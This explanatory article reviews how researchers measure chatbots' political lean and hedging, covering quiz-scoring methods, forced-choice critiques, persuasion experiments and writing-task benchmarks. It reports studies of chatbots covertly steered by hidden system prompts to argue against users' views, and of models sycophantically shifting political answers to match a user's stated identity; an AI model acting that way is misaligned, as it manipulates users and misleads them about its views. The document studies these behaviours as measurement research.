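# Measuring ideological direction and hedging in chatbot answers to contested value questions

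## Contested value questions and what researchers measure in the answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a company has set up for conversation. Most questions people ask chatbots have little to do with politics, but some do, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether the rich should pay more tax. Since about 2023, researchers have asked chatbots many such questions and scored the replies. They measure which side a reply favours, how far the chatbot avoids taking a side, and whether it treats the two sides alike. The scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the replies, so the methods need as much attention as the results.

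### Questions of value, questions of fact, and mixtures

A contested value question is one on which informed people disagree mainly because their values differ. An example is "Should there be a carbon tax?" Two people can accept every temperature record and still disagree about the tax, because one cares more about damage decades from now and the other about what heating costs a family this winter. "Is the climate warming?", by contrast, is a factual question, and measurements show that the answer is yes. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, use much the same pair of examples to explain how they chose 20 disputes in US politics for testing chatbots.

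A rough test of whether a dispute is mainly about values is to imagine that both sides accepted all the same facts, and ask how much of the disagreement would remain. None would remain on the warming question and nearly all would on abortion, with tariffs in between. Part of the argument over a tariff on imported steel is about economics, such as how much of the tariff domestic buyers end up paying, how many jobs the steel mills gain, and how many jobs disappear at firms that buy steel. Those questions have answers, even if economists still argue over the numbers. The rest is about how much a steelworker's job should count against slightly higher car prices for everyone, and whether a country should pay extra to make its own steel in case of war. One person may back the tariff without realising that it raises prices, and another may know this and be glad to pay, but both give the same answer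 in a survey.

Chatbot answers are hard to score when a question mixes facts and values. A chatbot that correctly reports that buyers bear most of a tariff's cost has stated a fact and also helped one side. A score for political lean counts that help but doesn't show whether it came from bias or accuracy. Stray and colleagues accept that facts and values are entangled, partly because people also disagree about which sources to trust. They add that a chatbot built never to change anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. Their list includes a $15 minimum wage, whose effect on employment is an empirical question, so the distinction between factual and value questions is one of degree.

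People also disagree about whether a given question is open. One participant in the study, shown a two-sided answer about publicly funded vouchers for private schools, objected, "There are not two sides of this coin." Stray and colleagues propose that a position deserves a hearing when enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it seems in the abstract. By that standard, whether a question counts as contested depends on the population. For example, Americans are divided over whether government should guarantee everyone health coverage, but Swedes would probably disagree about it much less.

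An identity question is a contested value question about groups such as sexes, races, religions or nationalities. Four of the 20 disputes are clear examples: whether transgender athletes must compete on teams matching the sex assigned at birth, whether to keep affirmative action programmes for women and minorities, whether employers should promote diversity, equity and inclusion, and whether to end birthright citizenship, which makes anyone born in the United States a citizen. The carbon tax is clearly not an identity question. Abortion is a borderline case because the law affects women, but much of the dispute is about the moral status of the fetus. Identity questions deserve separate attention because companies train chatbots not to demean groups, and that training may also affect their answers about policy.

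### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Should there be a carbon tax?" Here are four invented replies.

- One-sided: "Yes. Companies that emit carbon impose costs on everyone else, and a tax makes them pay. It cuts emissions more cheaply than regulation does, and the government can return the money to households."
- Leaning: "Supporters argue that the tax makes polluters pay for the harm they do. Opponents argue that it raises fuel bills, above all for poorer and rural families. Both have a point, but on balance I think the tax is worth having."
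- Even: "Supporters argue that the tax makes polluters pay for the harm they do. Opponents argue that it raises fuel bills, above all for poorer and rural families. Much depends on how you weigh future damage against present costs."
- Refusal: "I don't discuss political topics. Is there something else I can help with?"

They differ in three properties.

| Answer | Direction | Hedging | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
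| One-sided | Strongly for the tax | None | One side only |
| Leaning | Mildly for the tax | Some | Both sides present, one preferred |
| Even | Neither side | Strong | Both sides treated alike |
| Refusal | Neither side | Complete | Unknown from this answer alone |

Direction is which side an answer favours, and by how much. A researcher who recorded only direction would score a balanced answer and a refusal the same, even though only the balanced answer tells the user what the argument is about.

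Hedging means avoiding or softening a position. It can be a refusal, a disclaimer, a neutral option, a two-sided presentation or a qualification such as "on balance". A hedged answer can still have a direction, although the table may give the opposite impression. If the even answer were rewritten to give supporters three concrete benefits and opponents one vague worry, it would favour the tax. It would also be as hedged as before, because the chatbot would still state no preference.

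Balance is how equally a chatbot treats opposing sides, and often it can't be judged from a single answer. If one user asks for the best case for a carbon tax and another asks for the best case against, a chatbot that writes two equally good essays is balanced, even though each essay is one-sided. If it writes the first essay but declines the second request, it treats the sides unequally, though each reply may look normal on its own. The table leaves the balance of the refusal open because it depends on how the chatbot handles requests from the other side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states the company's aim of treating opposing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", which takes more than one reply to test.

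To get numbers, researchers can make the chatbot answer on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers that usually runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They can also let it write freely and have people or an LLM grader score the text. An LLM grader is a language model instructed to score answers against written criteria.

### What a chatbot's "opinion" is

The same model can answer the same question differently, depending on choices its developer or operator has made. In training on human preferences, people compare alternative replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Sampling temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, and at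 higher settings its reply may change each time someone asks the question.

These choices affect political answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave US survey questions to three families of models, before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which includes learning from human preferences. The raw models' answers were mostly near the centre of the American electorate. After training, all three families had moved left and were close to the average voter who identifies as a strong Democrat.

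When researchers refer to a model's "opinion" or "ideology", they mean a pattern in its answers under stated conditions. Aldahoul and colleagues compare this to the way political scientists place members of Congress by their votes, without knowing what they privately think. They point out that the comparison has limits. People feel some pressure to reconcile their views, because their party and friends notice when they don't, but a language model has no such pressure. Its answers also shift with the role that researchers assign to it. Most of the 43 models in the study looked moderate when prompted to rule on court cases as a Supreme Court justice, and strikingly liberal when prompted to answer a survey as a voter. Several declined to take a position when told to answer as a language model.

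The raw version of another model, Mistral Nemo, chose "support" on every survey item when that option came first, and "oppose" on every item when that came first. Nobody would call this pattern a belief, even though it is perfectly regular. A sentence such as "this chatbot favours gun control" therefore means only that, with the instructions and wording used, its answers fall on the pro-control side more often than on the other. The measurements do not depend on whether anything inside the model counts as a belief.

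### Whether the answers move people

Much of the interest in these patterns comes from a worry that chatbots will shift political views on a large scale. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. She also reports that chatbots have recommended candidates.

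Chatbots can shift people's political views when instructed to argue for a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. In the experiment with the most advanced models (GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and two versions of GPT-4o), participants ended up roughly 9 to 12 points closer to that position than people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

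Shifting people's support between candidates seems harder. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which about six minutes with a chatbot set up to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is still about four times the average effect of the political advertisements used for comparison. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the result may not carry over to real campaigns.

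Researchers who measure political lean usually worry that a chatbot will pull users towards its side even when it hasn't been told to persuade them. In an early test, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had voters discuss politics with one of three models that had no instruction to persuade. Stray and colleagues cite it as evidence that such conversations can change attitudes. Aldahoul and colleagues later ran a more targeted test and got a different result. They recruited 1,523 Americans and, for each of four topics, picked the models whose measured answers leaned furthest left and furthest right. Participants discussed a policy proposal with a model for three minutes and then chose to support or oppose the proposal. Models that weren't told to persuade had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and its margin of error excluded the smallest effect that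 the researchers had declared meaningful in advance. Instructing the models to argue their side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

This is some evidence against the quieter worry, since these were the most slanted models available on each topic. But the test was one short conversation with a yes-or-no outcome, which could miss a small change of mind. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used a finer scale. In that study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, or chatted about travel as a comparison. Again, the models had no instruction to persuade. On questions of US politics, participants' ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts movement in either direction and includes the ordinary variation in anyone's answers, so it is not a net shift towards one side. The six models did not differ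 reliably in their influence. Talking politics with a chatbot does seem to change what individuals say, but there is much weaker evidence that it draws them towards the chatbot's own lean.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether repeated exposure has a larger effect. The study gave 3,160 people a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, a hidden system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero and equals about 1 percentage point of support for a concrete proposal. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard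 deviations, or 21 points. Part of the reason for the small covert effect is that the subject seldom came up. Of the people assigned to the covert chatbot, 40% never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

The stronger reason to measure lean is that a few lines of hidden instructions were enough to make an ordinary chatbot persuasive in these experiments. Present evidence doesn't show large effects from ordinary use. Buyers have also begun to care about lean. Since July 2025, the US government has required "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders who regularly ask it the same questions may notice when its answers change.

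## Forced-choice questions and what they reveal

A forced-choice question requires a chatbot to pick one of a fixed set of options. A ready-made quiz of such questions is the quickest way to ask a chatbot the same political questions repeatedly. The answers are short, a program can score them, and anyone can repeat the quiz on newer models. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz launched in 2001 and designed for people.

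### How the Political Compass Test works

The test has 62 single-sentence propositions. Many are contested value questions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Some are identity questions, such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers". A few have little to do with policy, including one on abstract art and one on whether astrology explains things accurately. The options are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the 62 answers into two coordinates. One runs from −10 (economic left) to +10 (economic right), and the other from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

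The website calculates each coordinate by adding up the points assigned to the chosen answers, but it doesn't publish those points. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working backwards from the coordinates that the site returned. They found that 18 propositions count only towards the economic score, 43 count only towards the social score, and one, about monopolies, counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme option to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social proposition moves the social score by only 0.47. If a chatbot answered at random, its average position over many runs would be at the centre, but a single run would typically land about 2 points away from it on the economic axis.

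A study of a chatbot usually goes like this:

1. The researchers write a prompt with the proposition, the four options and, in most studies, an instruction to pick one.
2. They send it to the chatbot, either in a fresh conversation for each proposition or with many propositions in one message.
3. They work out which option the chatbot picked.
4. If it picked none, they ask again or fill the gap by some rule.
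5. They repeat the quiz, because answers can vary, and combine the runs.
6. They enter the answers on the website, or into a copy of its scoring formula, and read off the coordinates.

How researchers carry out these steps can change the result. For the second step, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cautious option of sending each proposition separately, so that no earlier answer can influence a later one. Even for the third step, which seems simple, researchers use two methods that can give different results.

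### Reading the text or the probabilities

To find which option a chatbot chose in a forced-choice question, researchers can either look for it in the written reply or use the probabilities the model computes before it writes anything. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token (a word or fragment of a word). If the options are lettered A to D, researchers can compare the probabilities of those four tokens and take the most probable letter as the answer.

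The researcher can also use all four probabilities. Debevc and colleagues multiply the points for each option by its probability and add up the results:

expected score = Σ over propositions, Σ over options, (probability of the option × points for the option)

Suppose the four options on a proposition are worth −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6 points, and a model gives them probabilities of 5%, 50%, 40% and 5%. Scoring only the most likely option gives −0.2, while the expected score across all four is −0.02. If this happened on all 18 economic propositions, the first method would put the model at −3.6, clearly on the left, and the second at −0.36, close to the centre. Both scores describe the model correctly, because its preference for the left-wing options is consistent but slight.

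A more serious problem is that the first token may have little to do with the reply. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), researchers relied on token probabilities because older models followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret. Chatbots do follow instructions, but they may begin with "Sure" or "I'm sorry". If a model is 98% likely to begin with "I'm sorry", the letters A to D share at most the remaining 2%, and the method still counts the most likely letter as the answer. Unless the researcher also checks the probability of a refusal, this is the strictest kind of forced choice, because the chatbot has no way to decline.

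*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a chatbot's first-token answer, the option it rates most probable as its first token, differs from the answer it writes out. The study put 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys to six chatbots. The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained part of the gap, but far from all of it. When the prompt included an example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method reported C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

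The written answer is usually the better measure for a chatbot, since users see only the text. It also did better on questions with known answers, such as a general-knowledge exam where the smallest Llama 2 got 41.0% right by its text and 34.9% by its first-token probabilities. Token probabilities are still useful for raw models, which often can't produce a tidy answer, and some researchers continue to use them more widely. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses them to score the Political Compass Test, averaging over two orders of the options.

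### The first findings and a reply

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release, using the Political Compass Test and two voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a visitor's answers with the positions of political parties. On 38 statements from the German application, which allows a neutral answer, ChatGPT matched the Greens best (72.4%) and the party that the study labels Nationalists worst (38.2%). The Dutch Greens came first on the Dutch application, and the Political Compass Test put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quadrant. The paper's total of 630 statements includes repeats and rewordings of 130 distinct ones. The Greens stayed first, once or twice in a tie, when the researchers reversed the order of the statements, negated them, changed their tone or translated them. However,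 ChatGPT seldom kept to the options, and its answers averaged 81 words.

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, avoided relying on the test's own scoring. They had the model answer the 62 propositions as itself, then as an average Democrat, then as an average Republican, 100 times each with the propositions shuffled. They then fitted the line

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × (answer as a partisan) + error

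across the propositions, once for each party. If the default answers follow the imitation Democrat's more closely than the imitation Republican's, the model leans Democratic. The study reported a "significant and systematic" bias towards the Democrats, and towards Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain when it repeated the exercise for those countries. The design is clever because each proposition serves as its own yardstick. Its weakness is that the yardstick comes from the model being measured, so a caricature of a Republican would distort the result.

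In Normal Tech's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that Motoki and colleagues had tested text-davinci-003, an older model than the ones behind ChatGPT at the time. When they put the same 62 propositions to ChatGPT directly, the GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only 5 outright, while the GPT-3.5 version declined on 33 and answered 24. Many of the responses they counted as declining did discuss the arguments, so these counts measure hedging more than refusal. When told to pick an option, both versions answered about 80% of the time. The original study used an even stricter prompt, which asked for a list in a fixed format, and the model never declined.

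The most damaging point came from a test by Colin Fraser, which was added to the critique as an update. The original prompt asked for the average Democrat's choice before the average Republican's. When Fraser swapped the two, the model's own answers mostly agreed with the Republican. According to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, Fraser had found the original lean in ChatGPT too, so the complaint about the wrong model probably mattered less than the order of the parties in the prompt. His test doesn't confirm or refute the other early studies, since Hartmann and colleagues hadn't asked about parties in their prompts, but it showed how easily a prompt could produce a large result.

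### What forcing changes

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, then tested the method. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten had pushed the models to pick an option, and only three had checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. One of the 12, David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), asked up to ten times and chose an answer at random if the model still hadn't given one.

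They ran their own experiments in January 2024 on ten models, all now old. They first showed each model a proposition and the four options without telling it to choose, and counted an answer as valid if it picked one option. They then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job, and finally that the user's grandmother would die.

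| Model | Valid answers without forcing | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Almost none |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None in one, a single answer in the other | At least 80.6% |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| Mistral 7B, first version | 75.8% | 100% |

When not forced to choose, Mistral gave valid answers 75.8% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-3.5, which all 12 earlier studies had tested, gave almost no valid answers until researchers forced it to choose. A few months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had used a different prompt and got GPT-4 to answer most propositions, so even how often a model avoids answering depends on the prompt.

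Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model said it couldn't have or express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. The 22 one-sided answers were hedged but still had a direction. Most of the 100 answers are what a user might reasonably want from a chatbot, but the test counts them as invalid.

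In the next experiment, Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening words, replacing "What is your opinion on the following proposition" with nine near-synonyms. They used the two models that had answered most reliably and kept the threat about losing a job in the prompt. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on a proposition and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" one, where the first coordinate is economic. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) between two other wordings. Each shift was about 3 points, more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own chart for the 2020 election. Mistral agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, so their direction was far more robust than their distance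 from the centre or their answer to any one question.

Finally, they dropped the options and asked for an open answer, such as a blog post or a comment at a town hall meeting. They still told the model to take a clear stance, and an LLM grader sorted the texts into agree, disagree or neither. The grader matched human readers on 99% of Mistral's sampled texts and all of GPT-3.5's. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it had options and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement. About two-thirds of the changed answers on the economic axis moved to the right, and most of those on the social axis moved towards libertarian.

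A third of the answers changed when the models wrote prose instead of choosing from a list, and every change was from agreement to disagreement. Röttger and colleagues count this as evidence that quizzes don't predict what models write. It is, whatever the cause, but the consistent direction suggests a cause other than politics. The models may be more willing to choose "agree" from a list than to defend a blunt slogan in prose. Since the test gives political points for agreeing, a habit like that will look like an ideology.

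### Current models

Newer models seem steadier, at least when researchers change only a few words. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test and two similar quizzes to 26 models from late 2025, and about 96% landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. They also gave seven models ten wordings adapted from those of Röttger and colleagues. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variation in scores, and differences in wording for 0.5%. Because these are shares of the total variation, wording could still move each model's score noticeably if the seven models are spread widely. Debevc and colleagues, who changed many more features of the prompt at once and used smaller models, found that phrasing, answer format and language all significantly influenced the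 results.

The same study by Sakhawat and colleagues also casts doubt on the "libertarian" label. Across models, scores on the social axis barely correlated with another quiz's measure of attitudes to authority (0.03), but correlated strongly with a measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). A chatbot that scores as "libertarian" may just be progressive about sex, religion and family.

Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs the website TrackingAI, which gives the Political Compass Test to the major chatbots every day. The prompt tells them to use "the provided choices only" and invites a justification of two to five sentences. If a chatbot refuses ten times, the site scores its most recent answer and marks the refusal. Lott chose this prompt after long testing because every chatbot would answer it. That helps produce a full set of scores but doesn't make the prompt neutral. The invitation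 to justify may also affect the scores, since Debevc and colleagues found that having a model write freely before it chooses changes its coordinates.

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one commenter reported that every model tested up to then, except one release of Grok, had scored left of centre on both of the test's axes. GPT-5.6 was the furthest left on both, while the much older GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, was among the most moderate. On this test, OpenAI's newer models haven't simply moved towards the centre.

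Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran a similar exercise by hand in late 2025. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, they gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center. They reused Rozado's prompt and, when needed, repeated the instruction to choose an option, up to five times. Most chatbots chose one after one or two reminders, and the mainstream ones that answered mostly leaned left. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered, always with some added context, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. When Sonnet 4.5 did pick an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted, but a scoring formula counts such an answer the same as a firm conviction.

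The models don't always refuse, either. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave the same test to models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Gemini, and both got left-leaning scores.

The Brookings results for chatbots that answered were also uneven. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since Rozado's study, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, built by the conservative social network Gab, came out furthest right on both quizzes. When the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of them. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, scored on the left.

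### Whether forcing uncovers a hidden lean

Many researchers who force an answer believe that it brings out something the usual polite reply conceals. One of the studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed describes its prompt as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". The argument has four premises:

1. Training leaves a chatbot with a tendency to favour one side of political disputes.
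2. Further training or instructions add a habit of hedging, which hides the tendency in ordinary replies.
3. Forcing a choice removes the hedging and leaves the tendency as it was.
4. The tendency also affects what the chatbot writes when nobody forces it, for example which arguments it develops most fully.

If all four are true, a forced-choice score is an easy way to measure something that matters to users. The intuition, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, is that it would be odd to call a model neutral if it always presents both sides but picks the left-wing policy every time it has to choose.

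The first two premises have reasonable support. Forced answers place nearly all models in the same quarter of the test, on several quizzes and under many wordings, whereas arbitrary answers would scatter around the centre. The 22 invalid replies that argued for one side are also consistent with models leaning one way while disclaiming a view.

The third premise is the weak one. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it takes is poor evidence about the model. Hedging may be as much a part of the model's behavior as any ideological lean. Forcing a choice removes the hedging, but it also puts the model in an unusual situation, and the answer is partly a response to that situation.

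Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment shows how much a model's answers can depend on who is asking. They gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew questions, and changed only how the user was introduced. Without an introduction, all six leaned left. On 500 strongly partisan Pew questions, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70 to 77% of the time. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43%. Five of the six also moved right of centre on the Political Compass Test. An equivalent introduction from a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less, partly because they were already so far left.

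Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were already adapting to an imagined user. When asked to describe the person behind the plain quiz prompt, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model might attribute its own answer to the user. Still, one sentence from the user can reverse the lean, so it is better described as a default than as a hidden conviction. A default can matter a great deal, because many users never state their political views.

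The fourth premise has mixed support. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models label the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and the quiz scores didn't predict the errors. With so few models, the test could have missed a modest link, and labelling articles is very different from giving advice. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a more relevant test, gave nine models the information booklets for Swiss referendums, which set out a concrete policy and the arguments on both sides, and asked them to vote. The left-wing lean familiar from abstract quizzes didn't appear in their votes. Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94% of the referendums, whichever side had proposed the change. Rozado, whose quizzes did much to establish the early findings, now acknowledges in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that such formats "do not reflect real-world human-AI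 interactions".

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion accepts that forcing reveals a tendency but argues that what matters is how well a model compensates for it in a real conversation. On this view, a model that leans strongly but reliably answers fairly could serve users better than one that leans weakly but doesn't, even though a forced-choice quiz would rank the first model lower. Tests can also apply milder pressure than a list of options. A Washington Post test let chatbots write freely but limited their answers to 30 words.

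The best way to answer these objections is to look at what models write when they aren't forced to choose. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with replies from naturally occurring political conversations, which a panel of three LLM graders classed as liberal, conservative or neither. The replies leaned liberal overall, as did the models' survey answers in the same study. On criminal justice, racial equality, economic inequality and the environment, the liberal framing was nearly unanimous across models. So the quizzes probably get the direction right on average. But the match holds only for averages, which can mislead. Grok's replies averaged out as moderate because they were conservative on national security and liberal on social justice.

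People also force chatbots to choose in everyday life, by asking for a yes or no or for the name of a candidate. A forced-choice item is a realistic test of how a chatbot handles those requests, but it is much less informative about how it answers someone who asks how a carbon tax works. A quiz can still detect change, such as Grok's move to the right, if the questions and the prompt stay the same. But a single forced answer can't support a claim that a chatbot "opposes" a particular policy, because about one answer in three flipped in the experiment that asked for the same opinions in prose.

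## Open answers, writing tasks and advice

When researchers don't give a chatbot a list of options, they can ask it a direct question, set it a writing task, or ask it for advice. These requests differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use and in how hard the replies are to score.

A direct question, such as "Should there be a carbon tax?", is like a quiz question without the answer options. People do ask chatbots such questions, and the reply usually stays on the subject, so a grader can identify its arguments fairly easily. It is harder to decide how much a mild preference at the end of two balanced paragraphs should count. Companies also probably train their chatbots most carefully on direct political questions, so a balanced reply may not predict much about how a chatbot handles other requests.

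In a writing task, such as "Write a short speech about a carbon tax", the user doesn't ask for the chatbot's view, so any lean has to come through in the text, which the user may pass on as their own. Such requests are common. In collections of real conversations, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025, *IssueBench*) found about 32,100 opening messages on political issues, and about 8,700 of them were requests for help with writing. But each kind of text has its own conventions. A speech, unlike a news article, usually argues for something, so a one-sided speech is weak evidence of a lean.

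A request for advice might be "I'm leaning towards voting for the carbon tax, help me think it through" or "Which party should I vote for?" The chatbot's influence matters most here, because the user is about to act. These replies are also the hardest to score, since good advice depends on who is asking. Recommending the socialist party to a committed socialist is sensible advice, whatever the chatbot's own lean. Researchers therefore have to invent users with different views, or use real ones, and compare what the chatbot tells each of them.

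### Direct questions and the 30-word limit

In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to each of six chatbots and sorted the replies by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, left-only replies made up 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% from Gab's Arya, 43% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% from Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave left-only replies 7% of the time and presented both sides in the other 93%. GPT-5.5 gave one right-only reply. Grok gave the most right-only replies, including some on trans rights, but it gave left-only replies more often.

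However, a system prompt told the chatbots to use no more than 30 words and ninth-grade language, to avoid the first person, and not to give "the essay" a title. A replication posted on LessWrong removed these conditions in stages for two of the six models.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's prompt | 80% | 38% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
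| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit and then the rest of the system prompt cut GPT-5.5's figure by more than half. The word "essay" may explain part of the second drop, since essays usually argue for one side, but the effects of individual sentences in the prompt were too similar to be sure.

The last row uses the same prompt but fewer questions. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That ruled out, for example, a question on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, where the Post had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before the filter (30 questions, each asked five times)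 and 95 after it. If those counts are right, 36 of the 55 GPT-5.5 answers that the filter removed were left-only (65%), compared with 15 of the 95 that it kept (16%). All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were among those removed. Both chatbots therefore look more balanced in this row only because the filter removed the questions on which they had been least balanced.

The filter is reasonable if the aim is to test contested value questions, because a question that most people in both parties answer the same way isn't contested. But the Post's prompt explains only part of the fall from 80% to 15.8%. On the Post's own questions, it accounts for the fall from 80% to 34%, and the rest comes from a disagreement about which questions belong in the test.

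Even the 15.8% figure is a poor measure of direction, because a reply can mention both sides and still prefer one. The replication had two LLM graders score the replies again under stricter criteria. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its replies, although it gave right-leaning arguments some substance in all but 21.1%. The graders rated 67.4% of its replies left of centre overall, most of them mildly, and 10.5% of all its replies were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a preference for the left in 29.5% of its replies, all of which gave a substantive account of the right's case. The graders rated 81.1% of its replies even-handed overall.

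The replication therefore refutes the most alarming reading of the Post's figures, which is that GPT-5.5 ordinarily gives users only the left's side. It also confirms that the model leans left. Part of the Post's result still holds. All six chatbots had the same 30-word limit, which makes balance harder but not impossible, since Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every reply. When GPT-5.5 left a side out, it left out the right 24 times and the left once. Anyone who asks it for a one-sentence answer will probably see the same pattern.

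### Writing tasks built from real requests

IssueBench is meant to measure political lean in the kind of prose people ask chatbots to write. Paul Röttger led the work, as he did the experiment in which a third of the quiz answers flipped when the models wrote prose. Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations. They picked out the political messages, grouped them by subject, and drew 212 issues from the groups. Four annotators then removed the issue and any slant from the messages that asked for writing help, leaving the rest unchanged, including the spelling. One of the 3,916 resulting templates reads "write me a poeem about", followed by a blank for the issue.

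Each issue comes in a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Putting every version of every issue into every template gives about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of 1,000 templates. An LLM grader sorted each text into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. The researchers counted it as a default stance if at least half of a model's texts on an issue fell into the same category.

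All eight models had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues when the wording was neutral. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, writing neutrally on 69 and favouring one side on 111. Some of those 111 stances are uncontroversial, since the list of issues includes domestic violence and white supremacy. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree, while it wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion.

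The wording of the issues may explain some of this contrast. "The ethics of abortion" names a debate, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" names one side's goal. A poem about reducing emissions will tend to favour it, whoever the writer is. Filling the template with "the cost of cutting carbon emissions" might well have produced the opposite lean.

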